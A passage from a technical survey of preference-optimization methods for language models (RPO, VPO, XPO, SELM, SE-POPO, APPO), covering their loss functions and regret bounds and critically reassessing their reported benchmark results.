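This proves that the DPO loss doesn't rule out $c$, but not that DPO training moves toward $c$. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent from the reference policy would raise the logit of $a$, lower the logit of $b$ by the same amount and leave the logit of $c$ unchanged, so the probability of $c$ would fall. In a neural network, the responses share weights, so an update that favours $a$ over $b$ can also raise the probability of $c$.

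The example also shows a limit of using chosen responses as the baseline. Under the true rewards, a judge would prefer $b$ to $a$ 38% of the time. In that case, the same loss would make the policy always answer $b$, for an expected reward of 0.5, again below the reference policy's. A single comparison can make the policy this extreme because the rewards have no bounds. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ were 1, the solution would answer $a$ 69% of the time, $b$ 25% and $c$ 6%.

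With more data, the penalty weight matters too. The next table gives the exact minimizer of the DPO+SFT loss in the running example. The winning responses are the baseline, the reference policy picks A, B and C equally often, and $\beta=0.1$.

| $\alpha$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 100 | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| No limit (the baseline itself) | 67% | 30% | 3% |

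A moderate weight moves the policy from C to A, which has much stronger evidence. A very large weight makes the policy imitate the winning responses, including B in its 31 wins, even though A beat B in most of their comparisons.

One can also see the effect in the gradient. For a single pair with the chosen response as the baseline, a training step moves the policy along

$$\beta(w+\eta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\beta w\,\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x),$$

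where $w$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the wrong outcome. With $\eta=0$, the two coefficients are equal, and the loss can fall while both responses become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Liu and colleagues argue that $\beta$ changes only the size of DPO's gradient, while $\eta$ changes its direction. This is right for one pair, but over a whole dataset $\beta$ also changes how much weight each pair gets, and so the direction of the total.

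At the start of training $w$ is 1/2, so with $\eta=0.005$, the value Liu and colleagues use, the SFT term adds only 1% to the gradient on the chosen response. The DPO term shrinks as the policy fits the pair, but the SFT term keeps its weight and becomes the larger of the two once $w$ falls below 0.005, at an implicit reward gap of about 5.3.

### Tests of RPO

Liu and colleagues tested RPO in 2024 on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. The "beta" series started from a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts as preference data. The "gemma" series started from a fine-tuned Gemma 7B and used a mixture of public preference datasets with about 7,000 comparisons. Both series used the chosen responses as the baseline, and RPO and DPO shared every other setting.

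GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 200 held-out prompts from each dataset. Liu and colleagues discarded judgements they considered unusable, which left 150. They also ran two public benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model beats GPT-4 on 805 questions, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

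| | Beta: RPO | Beta: DPO | Gemma: RPO | Gemma: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate, 150 prompts (%) | 56.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 23.28 | 21.15 | 15.51 | 15.36 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, uncorrected (%) | 21.01 | 17.27 | 13.85 | 13.69 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |

RPO is ahead in every row, but most of the differences are within sampling error. A win rate of 56% on 150 prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.56\times0.44/150}\approx4.1$ points, so a 95% interval runs from about 48% to 64%. The gemma result is one standard error above 50%. Pooling the two results gives 55%, about 1.7 standard errors above 50%. If the true win rate is 56%, a test would need about 540 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

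On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled difference between the two models is 2.13 points in the beta series and 0.15 in the gemma series, with standard errors of about 2.1 and 1.8 if the models' results are treated as independent. The true standard errors are probably smaller, since both models answered the same questions, but the gemma difference is negligible either way. The beta difference without length control is stronger evidence, at 3.74 points or about 1.9 standard errors, but correcting for length removes part of it.

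These calculations leave out variation between training runs, and Liu and colleagues list only one random seed. They trained their own DPO model using the published setup of the official beta-series DPO model, but theirs scored 8 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval than the official model's 13.20. That gap is nearly four times RPO's advantage, so a small change in the setup can affect the score more than the SFT term does.

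The benchmarks also use different prompts from the training data. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the comparator is the best policy for every prompt, the error bound grows by a factor of at most the largest ratio of test density to training density for any prompt. To argue that this ratio is moderate, they plot prompt embeddings along two principal components and find that the datasets overlap. This is weak evidence, because the embeddings have 1,536 dimensions and prompts that look close in the plot can be far apart in the other dimensions.

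Another test on tasks with known answers gives a clearer result for the gemma series. It used a variant that divides the SFT term by the length of the chosen response, with a coefficient of 0.2.

| Accuracy (%) | RPO | DPO | Before preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.9 | 45.3 | 45.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 79.1 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 49.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
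| MBPP (short Python programs) | 54.2 | 54.2 | 50.3 |
| MBPP Plus | 46.3 | 43.9 | 44.2 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a difference of 4.6 points is about 2.4 standard errors even if the models' results are treated as independent. RPO improved mathematics accuracy, while DPO did not change it. But the two methods scored the same on MBPP and almost the same on ARC-Challenge, so the gain isn't general.

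### Tests of offline VPO

Cen and colleagues first tested offline VPO on two simulated problems, one with ten possible responses to a single prompt and one with 50 responses and rewards linear in ten features. The policy that generated the data also served as the reference and calibration policy. In averages over 50 runs, both VPO and greedy maximum likelihood improved with more data, and VPO's shortfall was consistently smaller.

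For the language model experiments, they trained Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL on ARC-Challenge. Each training question gave three comparisons, pairing the correct answer with each wrong one. They tuned VPO, DPO and IPO on validation data, trained each for 3,000 steps and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. VPO had the highest accuracy on all three models, and its advantage was more evident on the larger models. It also avoided DPO's decline after 1,000 steps.

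The ARC-Challenge test doesn't isolate the benefit of pessimism, because the calibration policy was the correct answer to each training question. That policy was already the best possible one for those questions, and the added term was ordinary supervised training on the answer key. A model trained only to imitate the correct answers might have done as well, but Cen and colleagues didn't include one. The correct answer also won every comparison, so the data had no noise. No finite reward fits such data best, so DPO keeps widening the gap between right and wrong answers throughout training, which may explain its decline. The simulated problems are a fairer test of pessimism, but they are very small.

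In more recent experiments, published in 2026, Barla and colleagues found that DPO+SFT performed worse than two other pessimistic methods, the PEPO ensemble and the method of Huang and colleagues. However, PEPO trains several policies, while DPO+SFT trains only one and requires almost no more computation than DPO.

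## Changing one sign to turn pessimism into optimism

An offline learner has good reason to avoid responses that judges have rarely compared, because it can't collect more data about them. An online learner can, so it often pays to try such responses. Either one turns out to be good, or the learner finds out that it isn't. Optimism, the rule that follows from this, judges each policy by the highest value that the data leave plausible. In VPO, Cen and colleagues switch between the two rules by changing one sign:

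$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big[\ell(r)-s\,\alpha\,J^\star(r)\big],\qquad s=+1\text{ online},\quad s=-1\text{ offline}.$$

As before, $J^\star(r)$ is the best value any policy can achieve under $r$, and $\mathcal R$ contains the rewards that average zero under the calibration policy. With $s=+1$, the learner prefers the reward with the highest $J^\star(r)$ among those that fit about equally well.

Online, the weight $\alpha$ turns some of a policy's losses to the baseline into wins, whereas offline it turned some wins into losses. In the running example, with B as the baseline, $\alpha=0.5$ and no KL penalty, the most favourable reward for always answering C counts C's 3 wins in 4 as 3.5, which raises C's reward from 1.10 to 1.95. The same weight raises A's reward only from 0.85 to 0.87.

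### Correcting a bias in maximum likelihood

The idea comes from work by Kumar and Becker in 1982 on controlling a system with unknown dynamics. According to *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020), they studied a controller that fits a model by maximum likelihood and then acts as if the model were correct. The fitted model converges, but it can converge to the wrong dynamics. In the limit it correctly predicts what happens under the controller's own policy, so the value it predicts is the value this policy achieves. That value can't exceed the best achievable value, so any lasting error in estimating the best achievable value is an underestimate.

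Suppose C is the best response but has won only one of its four comparisons. A greedy learner chooses A every time, collects no more data on C and never discovers the mistake. If it had overrated C instead, new data would have corrected the error.

Kumar and Becker's remedy adds $\alpha(t)J(\theta)$ to the log-likelihood, where $J(\theta)$ is the best long-run reward under model $\theta$. The weight $\alpha(t)$ grows without limit, so it eventually outweighs any fixed number of unlucky observations. It also grows more slowly than $t$, so the bias becomes negligible next to the likelihood, as *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) explains. With comparison data, the weight shifts a response's win rate by $\alpha/n$, which vanishes if $n$ grows faster than $\alpha$.

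*Maximize to Explore* (2023) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning with general function classes. In each round, the learner picks the hypothesis that maximizes its predicted value minus $\eta$ times its loss on the data so far, then acts to collect more data. Here $\eta$ multiplies the loss, so a larger $\eta$ means less optimism.

### The online loop and its regret bound

In each round of online VPO, the learner samples a prompt and two responses from its current policy, asks a judge which is better and adds the answer to the dataset. It then minimizes

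$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

This is the offline loss with the second sign reversed, so the added term pushes the policy away from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. The DPO term determines where the probability goes instead, because moving it to a response that has lost many comparisons raises the loss more than moving it to one that judges have hardly seen.

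Cen and colleagues bound the *regret*, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, for rewards that are linear in $d$ features:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big[J^\star(r^*)-J(r^*,\pi_t)\big]\ \le\ \tilde O\Big(e^{2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa_{\text{cal}}\,d\,T}\Big),\qquad \kappa_{\text{cal}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $C$ limits the length of the coefficient vectors, and no feature vector is longer than 1. The average shortfall per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The prescribed $\alpha$ grows like $\sqrt T$, just as the offline $\alpha$ grew like the square root of the number of comparisons. Collecting $M$ comparisons per round divides the regret bound by $\sqrt M$.

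The proof, which Cen and colleagues adapted from *Maximize to Explore*, splits each round's shortfall in two:

$$\big[J^\star(r^*)-J^\star(r_t)\big]+\big[J(r_t,\pi_t)-J(r^*,\pi_t)\big].$$

The first bracket is at most $[\ell(r^*)-\ell(r_t)]/\alpha$, because the learner chose $r_t$ over $r^*$. The second is how much $r_t$ overestimates the value of the learner's policy. The learner collects its data from that policy, so this error can't stay large for long. Pessimism removes the error on the learner's policy but leaves the error on the comparator, which only the existing data can limit. The offline guarantee therefore requires coverage of the comparator, which the online guarantee doesn't need.

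The exponential factor makes the bound very loose. With $C=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. Even with $\kappa_{\text{cal}}=1$ and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 2, the full range of rewards, only after about 7 billion comparisons per feature. Most of this looseness comes from drawing both responses from the current policy. The rewards are measured relative to $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, but the current policy may produce the calibration responses only $e^{-2C/\beta}/\kappa_{\text{cal}}$ times as often as $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ does, so the data may contain little information about them.

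### Order doesn't matter, but the loss is harder to minimize

The offline derivation had to swap a max and a min, which required a convex class of rewards or something close to it. The online derivation needs no such condition, because the reward and the policy pull in the same direction:

$$\min_r\Big[\ell(r)-\alpha\max_\pi J(r,\pi)\Big]=\min_{r,\,\pi}\big[\ell(r)-\alpha J(r,\pi)\big]=\min_\pi\min_r\big[\ell(r)-\alpha J(r,\pi)\big].$$

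In the earlier example with responses S and T, the pessimistic value was 4/3 or 2, depending on who chose first. The optimistic value is 3 in either order, which is the lead of S under the second reward. (Turning the result into a loss over policies still requires a policy class that contains the best policy for each reward.)

The pessimistic objective is easier to optimize than the optimistic one. The likelihood loss is convex in the reward, and so is $J^\star$, because it is a maximum of affine functions of the reward. The pessimistic learner, used offline, minimizes the sum of the two. This sum is convex over a convex reward class, so every local minimum is global. The optimistic learner, used online, instead minimizes the loss minus $J^\star$, which can have several separate minima.

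Suppose C has won one of four comparisons, B is the baseline, $\alpha=2$ and there is no KL penalty. At one local minimum, A's reward rises from 0.85 to 0.94 and C's stays at −1.10, so the learner answers A. At another, A's reward stays at 0.85 and C's rises to 1.10, so the learner answers C. The loss is about 1.8 lower at the first minimum, but gradient descent that starts near the second stays there.

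In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) present a closely related method, XPO, and find the same difficulty with policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features up to normalization. The optimistic term makes their objective non-convex. They expect the optimization to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks, and note that the objective becomes convex once $\beta$ is about as large as the reward range. With neural networks, both the optimistic and the pessimistic losses are non-convex in the weights, so pessimism's advantage is less clear in practice.

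In ordinary reinforcement learning, choosing both the value estimate and the policy by maximization helps in designing algorithms. The *Maximize to Explore* objective contains a maximum over actions, which is slow to compute when there are many of them. (VPO avoids this because the KL penalty gives a formula for the best policy.) In *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) derive this objective by maximizing value subject to the Bellman optimality equation and then replacing the constraint with a penalty. They instead use the Bellman equation for an explicit policy, which contains no maximum over actions, and optimize the value estimate and the policy together. The resulting *value-incentivized actor-critic* has regret of order $dH^2\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features and each of the $T$ episodes has $H$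 steps. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show whether the joint objective is easier to train.

### A loss with no lower limit

The pessimistic policy loss can't fall below zero, because the DPO loss and $-\log\pi$ are never negative. The optimistic loss has no such lower bound. In the running example, C has lost to B once. With $\alpha=1$, the bonus has the same effect as changing that result to a win for C. C then has only wins, so no finite reward fits best. With $\alpha>1$, raising C's reward by one unit eventually worsens the fit by one unit but increases the bonus by $\alpha$ units, so the objective falls without limit as the policy's probability of B goes to zero.

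The problem is worse for language models because almost every sampled response is unique. If a calibration response lost its only comparison, lowering its probability improves both terms, and a sufficiently flexible policy can lower the loss without limit at any positive $\alpha$. The same is true of a calibration response that was never in a comparison.

The theorems rule this out by assumption. Cen and colleagues bound the reward coefficients, and Xie and colleagues require $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|\le V_{\max}/\beta$ for every policy in the class. In practice, developers use small weights and stop training early. The effect of $\alpha$ therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so a value that works in one training setup may not work in another.

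### XPO and SELM

XPO and SELM both appeared in May 2024, within days of VPO. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM. XPO and SELM use the reference policy for calibration, so their bonus lowers the log-probability of that policy's responses.

XPO also changes how the learner collects data. It draws one response from the current policy and the other from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so each comparison includes a calibration response. Xie and colleagues say that drawing both from the current policy can stop the learner from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers the good responses. Their bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. For a finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the best KL-regularized policy, the best policy found in $T$ rounds falls short by at most order

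$$(V_{\max}+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}},\qquad C_{\text{cov}}=\inf_\mu\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $R$ is the reward range. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution $\mu$ could cover every policy in the class. With three responses it is at most 3, whatever the reference policy, since $\mu$ can pick each a third of the time. In the running example's actual data, by contrast, the policy that always answers C had a coverage of 52. For language models, coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses unless the policies in the class overlap a great deal.

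Xie and colleagues also prove that some form of deliberate exploration is necessary. Online DPO repeats DPO on fresh responses from the current policy, without an exploration bonus. Even with only two responses, for any $\beta$ below about 0.087 there is a reference policy for which online DPO has a constant probability of spending $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds at least 1/8 below the best value. That is about 134,000 rounds when $\beta=0.01$. Online DPO fails in this case because the reference policy gives the better response so rarely that the learner never samples it.

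SELM has a regret bound that also grows like $\sqrt T$, but the proof uses XPO's technique and analyses a different algorithm from the one in the experiments. In the experiments, Zhang, Yu and colleagues split a preference dataset into three parts. For each prompt in a part, the current model generates a new response, and a small ranking model compares it with the two responses already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three become the training pair. After training on each part, the new policy becomes the reference policy, so the bonus pushes the learner away from its latest version instead of the original model.

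### Tests of the three methods

The main experiments compare each method with iterative DPO, which uses the same loop without the bonus. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates after three rounds.

| Method and starting model | With bonus (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 8B (fine-tuned) | 29.35 | 27.33 |
| SELM, Zephyr 7B (fine-tuned) | 24.25 | 22.19 |
| SELM, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.67 | 33.17 |
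| VPO, Zephyr 7B (fine-tuned) | 22.15 | 22.19 |

The differences are small. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move win rates by 3 to 4 points, which is more than any gain in the table. SELM improved the fine-tuned Zephyr model by 16.2 points, but DPO alone improved it by 14.2. Cen and colleagues report that VPO beats DPO on this benchmark, but they compare each method's best round, which is the first for VPO and the third for DPO. After three rounds the two are level. On MT-Bench, VPO scored 7.61 and DPO 7.46.

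The difference between XPO and DPO was clearer on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Over three rounds, DPO's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.9%, while XPO's rose to 76.0%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also varied the weight on SELM's bonus. A very small weight gave almost the same results as DPO, and a large one made the bonus less effective.

Cen and colleagues ran two further tests of online VPO. On simulated problems with 10 or 50 responses, a well-chosen $\alpha$ gave lower total regret than greedy maximum likelihood in the long run, but slightly more regret in the first 100 rounds. On TL;DR summaries, with one language model as the policy and a larger one as the judge, VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. Of the two weights they tried, 0.1 did better than 0.01 in direct comparisons with online DPO. Early losses followed by later gains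 are what one would expect from exploration, but three rounds of training may be too few to show this pattern.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) compares all three methods in the same setup, with a reward model judging the responses. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out UltraFeedback prompts.

| Starting model | DPO (%) | SELM (%) | XPO (%) | VPO (%) |
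|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 78.4 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3 8B (fine-tuned) | 73.1 | 74.2 | 72.4 | 71.6 |

The bonus helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three, and no method beat DPO on both models. Li, Oh and Li were testing a rival method, so they may have tuned these baselines less carefully than the original researchers did. Even so, the evidence for a general benefit on chat tasks is weak.

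### Do the bonuses favour familiar responses?

Li, Oh and Li also argue that the theory behind these bonuses is wrong. According to their central lemma, adding $J^\star(r)$ to the reward fit under a KL penalty leaves the learned policies unchanged. They prove similar results for other divergences and conclude that existing bonuses favour responses the reference policy already makes likely.

The proof of the lemma replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For that version of the reward, $\log Z_r(x)=0$ for every prompt. Since $J^\star(r)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\log Z_r(x)]$, the bonus is zero.

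However, this substitution fixes the reward's arbitrary constant at the value that makes the bonus zero. If the constant were free, the bonus would be unbounded. VPO fixes the constant with the calibration policy, so the bonus becomes $-\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, which depends on the policy. SELM achieves the same by subtracting the reference policy's reward. The lemma is therefore a good argument for including a baseline, but it doesn't apply to VPO, XPO or SELM.

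Li, Oh and Li largely concede this, accepting that the losses as implemented are effective and showing that all three fit their own framework. Their test for optimism is that a bonus should favour a response less when the reference policy gives it more often. The XPO and SELM bonus, $-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi]$, passes this test. Its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, so at a given $\pi(y)$ it most discourages the responses that the reference policy gives most often.

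They also object that VPO's implementation calibrates on rejected responses, whose average reward isn't zero. A nonzero average is harmless by itself, since one can shift the rewards for each prompt until any fixed policy averages zero. But rejected responses depend on what the learner has tried before, while Cen and colleagues' theorem needs a calibration policy fixed in advance. Rejected responses have also just lost a comparison, which is the case where the loss has no lower bound.

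A more basic weakness is that a response can be rare under the reference policy without its reward being uncertain. Judges may already have compared it many times and found it bad. The bonus still pushes the policy toward it, and only the DPO term counteracts this. Li, Oh and Li's test has the same weakness because it measures rarity, not the number of comparisons.

Their own method, GEB, replaces $-\log\pi$ with other decreasing functions of $\pi$, such as $-\pi$. Its most interesting test used 12,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, models trained with GEB solved 28% to 29% of the problems on AIME 2025, a competition exam, compared with 23% for DPO. On OlympiadBench, the figures were about 65% and 58%. These gains are larger than those on chat tasks, which fits the expectation that exploration matters most when good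 answers are rare. But the test didn't include XPO, SELM or VPO, so it doesn't show that GEB's choice of function is better than theirs.

### Removing the exponential dependence on the reward range

XPO's bound still contains $e^{2R}$, which Xie and colleagues call intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an online learner can avoid this exponential factor by choosing better opponents.

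The exponential comes from comparing good responses with a weak one. Suppose two responses are 4 and 6 units better than the reference policy's response. They beat that response 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so it takes many such comparisons to tell which of the two is better. If they were compared directly, the better one would win 88% of the time.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore works in stages. Each stage compares the learner's responses with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent is the reference policy in the first stage and the previous stage's result in each later one. The bonus favors a high predicted win rate against the opponent rather than a high predicted reward. Even when the opponent is weak, each stage improves the reward by at least a constant amount. After about $R$ stages, the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative.

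SE-POPO needs on the order of $dR^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards. For $R=5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000, while XPO's bound implies a factor of $e^{4R}$, or about 490 million. However, the two bounds use different assumptions. The main SE-POPO theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and an appendix extends it to more general classes.

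In their experiments, Chen and colleagues simplified the bonus to $\sigma\big(-\beta\log(\pi(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'))\big)$, averaged over the opponent's responses $y'$. This lies between 0 and 1, so it also gives the loss a lower limit. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, SE-POPO reached 40.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval after three rounds, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, their win rates against the starting model were much closer, at 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4% respectively. The bonuses in SE-POPO and XPO also made responses about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, since writing longer responses is an easy way to make the old ones less likely.

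They also tested the choice of opponent separately, using DPO without a bonus. When both responses came from the current policy, the model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time after three rounds. When one came from the reference policy, the model won 89.4% of the time, and its rewards barely changed between the second and third rounds. XPO's theorem supports the second arrangement, although Xie and colleagues also allow opponents drawn from a mixture of past policies. A fixed opponent provides a stable baseline but becomes less informative as the learner improves. SE-POPO's stages are a compromise between a fixed opponent and the current policy. An offline learner can't choose its opponent because its comparisons are already fixed.

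## Solving the game with alternating updates

Choosing the reward first turns the penalized game into a single policy loss, but this requires a convex or nearly convex class of rewards. Several methods instead keep both players and update them in turn. Each round, they update the reward model to reduce the current policy's lead over the baseline while still fitting the preference data, then update the policy to score higher under the new reward model.

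### Why the average policy is nearly optimal

Write the penalized objective as $F(\pi,r)=V(r,\pi)+[\ell(r)-\ell(\hat r)]/\alpha$, so that $P_\alpha(\pi)=\min_r F(\pi,r)$. Suppose that in each of $T$ rounds the reward player finds the exact worst reward $r_t$ for the policy $\pi_t$. The policy player's *regret* measures how much better the best fixed policy would have done against the same rewards:

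$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_\pi\sum_{t}F(\pi,r_t)-\sum_{t}F(\pi_t,r_t).$$

Let $\bar\pi$ be the average policy, which picks one of $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ at random and answers with it. Then

$$P_\alpha(\bar\pi)\ \ge\ \frac1T\sum_t P_\alpha(\pi_t)\ =\ \frac1T\sum_t F(\pi_t,r_t)\ =\ \max_\pi\frac1T\sum_tF(\pi,r_t)-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}\ \ge\ \max_\pi P_\alpha(\pi)-\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_T}{T}.$$

The first step holds because $P_\alpha$ is concave in the policy's probabilities, and the second because $r_t$ is the worst reward for $\pi_t$. The third is the definition of regret. The last holds because $F$ is never below its minimum over rewards. If each $r_t$ is only within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the average policy loses at most another $\varepsilon$.

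This argument works even if the class of rewards isn't convex, but it requires finding the worst reward in every round, which can be NP-hard, as the satisfiability example showed.

A standard low-regret rule is *multiplicative weights*, which sets $\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{h\,r_t(x,y)}$ for a small step size $h$. If the objective has no KL penalty and rewards lie in a range of width $R$, the best $h$ keeps the average regret against a policy $\pi^*$ over $T$ rounds below $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_1)/(2T)}$. If $\pi^*$ always gives one response that has probability $e^{-100}$ under $\pi_1$, reducing this bound to $0.1R$ takes 5,000 rounds, each with a newly computed worst reward.

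The policy has to move gradually. In the running example, A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4. With B as the baseline and $\alpha=1$, suppose the learner switches to its best response every round. If it always answers C, the worst reward gives C the same value as B, so the learner switches to A. If it always answers A, the worst reward lowers A's value to 0.80 and leaves C's at 1.10, so the learner switches back. It alternates forever, so the average policy answers A and C equally often. That policy's penalized value is 0.81, below both the optimum of 0.86 and the 0.82 from always answering A.

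### Gradient steps for both players

A cheaper approach is *simultaneous gradient descent–ascent*, in which both players take one gradient step at the same time. On $f(x,y)=xy$, where one player picks $x$ to lower $f$ and the other picks $y$ to raise it, the equilibrium is $(0,0)$. A step of size $h$ gives $x'=x-hy$ and $y'=y+hx$, so

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+h^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. With $h=0.1$, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, but 1,000 steps multiply it by about 145. *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020) describes the same divergence for unconstrained bilinear games in general.

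If the players take turns, the second player responds to the new $x$, so $y'=y+hx'$. The quantity $x^2+y^2-hxy$ stays constant, so for $h<2$ the point $(x,y)$ circles the equilibrium without converging to it.

With alternating updates, the average of the iterates converges. Every update changes $x$ by $-hy$, so the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_0-x_T)/(hT)$, which shrinks like $1/T$ as long as $x_T$ stays bounded. Under simultaneous updates $x_T$ grows exponentially, so the average diverges. Probabilities are bounded, so in games over probabilities even simultaneous updates converge on average. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves that alternating updates have an average error of order $1/T$ if some equilibrium gives every option a positive probability. The paper's numerical worst-case calculations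 suggest that simultaneous updates only achieve $1/\sqrt T$.

A KL penalty can make the last policy converge, not just the average. In the toy game, subtracting $\tfrac\beta2y^2$ from $f$ has the same effect. For $\beta<2$, simultaneous updates then spiral inward whenever $h<\beta$. Convergence is slow when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$ and $h=0.05$, the distance to the equilibrium halves about every 550 steps. *Dealing with unbounded gradients in stochastic saddle-point optimization* (2024) stabilizes noisy gradient updates similarly, using penalties that pull both players toward their starting points.

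None of these results carries over to neural networks. The worst-case value is concave in the policy's probabilities but not in the network's weights, and a few gradient steps on a reward model may not come close to the worst reward. The average policy is also awkward to use. Averaging the networks' weights gives a different policy, so the developer has to store all $T$ networks. Developers normally keep the last network, but *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) points out that a guarantee about averages can hold even when the process cycles instead of settling down.

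### APPO and its absolute-difference penalty

Kang and Oh call their method *Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization* (APPO). It first fits $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood. In later rounds, the adversary pays for moving away from $\hat r$ instead of for fitting the preferences badly:

$$r_t=\arg\min_r\ \Big[\bar r(\pi_t)-\bar r(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\big|\mathrm{gap}_r-\mathrm{gap}_{\hat r}\big|\Big].$$

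Here $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward of trajectories from $\pi$, and $\mathrm{gap}_r$ is the difference in reward under $r$ between two trajectories from the baseline policy $\mu$, which collected the data. A developer can estimate the penalty on unlabelled pairs of trajectories. A larger $\lambda$ means less pessimism.

The more obvious penalty is the average likelihood loss with a weight of 1. Kang and Oh reject it because it omits the Lagrange multiplier that the constrained problem would need. A weight of 1 on the averaged loss means $\alpha=N$. In the running example, with B as the baseline, the learner then answers B 80% of the time, A 19% and C 1%, and these percentages stay the same if every count is 100 times as large. Liu and colleagues' theorem avoids this with a weight that grows like $\sqrt N$.

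The absolute-difference penalty can keep a fixed weight. To see what it does, suppose there is one prompt and $\mu$ gives response $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$. Lowering the reward of $y$ by $u$ lowers the policy's lead by $(\pi(y)-\mu(y))u$ and costs the adversary $2\lambda\mu(y)(1-\mu(y))u$. The adversary therefore leaves $y$ alone as long as

$$\pi(y)\ \le\ \mu(y)\big[1+2\lambda(1-\mu(y))\big],$$

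and past that point it lowers the reward of $y$ as far as the class allows. In the running example, C makes up 4 of 208 responses, so with $\lambda=5$ the limit for C is 21%. The learner answers C 21% of the time and A otherwise (if C's reward can fall by more than 0.25). More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't change this. APPO's penalty thus works like a cap on how far the policy can move from the data, and within the cap the learner trusts the best fit.

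Kang and Oh give two algorithms. *APPO-rollout* runs the current policy to collect trajectories, finds $r_t$, estimates the value of each action from further trajectories and updates the policy by multiplicative weights. It needs known transitions or the ability to interact with the environment. The main algorithm, APPO, avoids this by having the adversary choose a value function $f$ instead of a reward. The Bellman equation assigns a reward to each $f$, and the policy's lead over $\mu$ becomes

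$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{(s_h,a_h)\sim\mu}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

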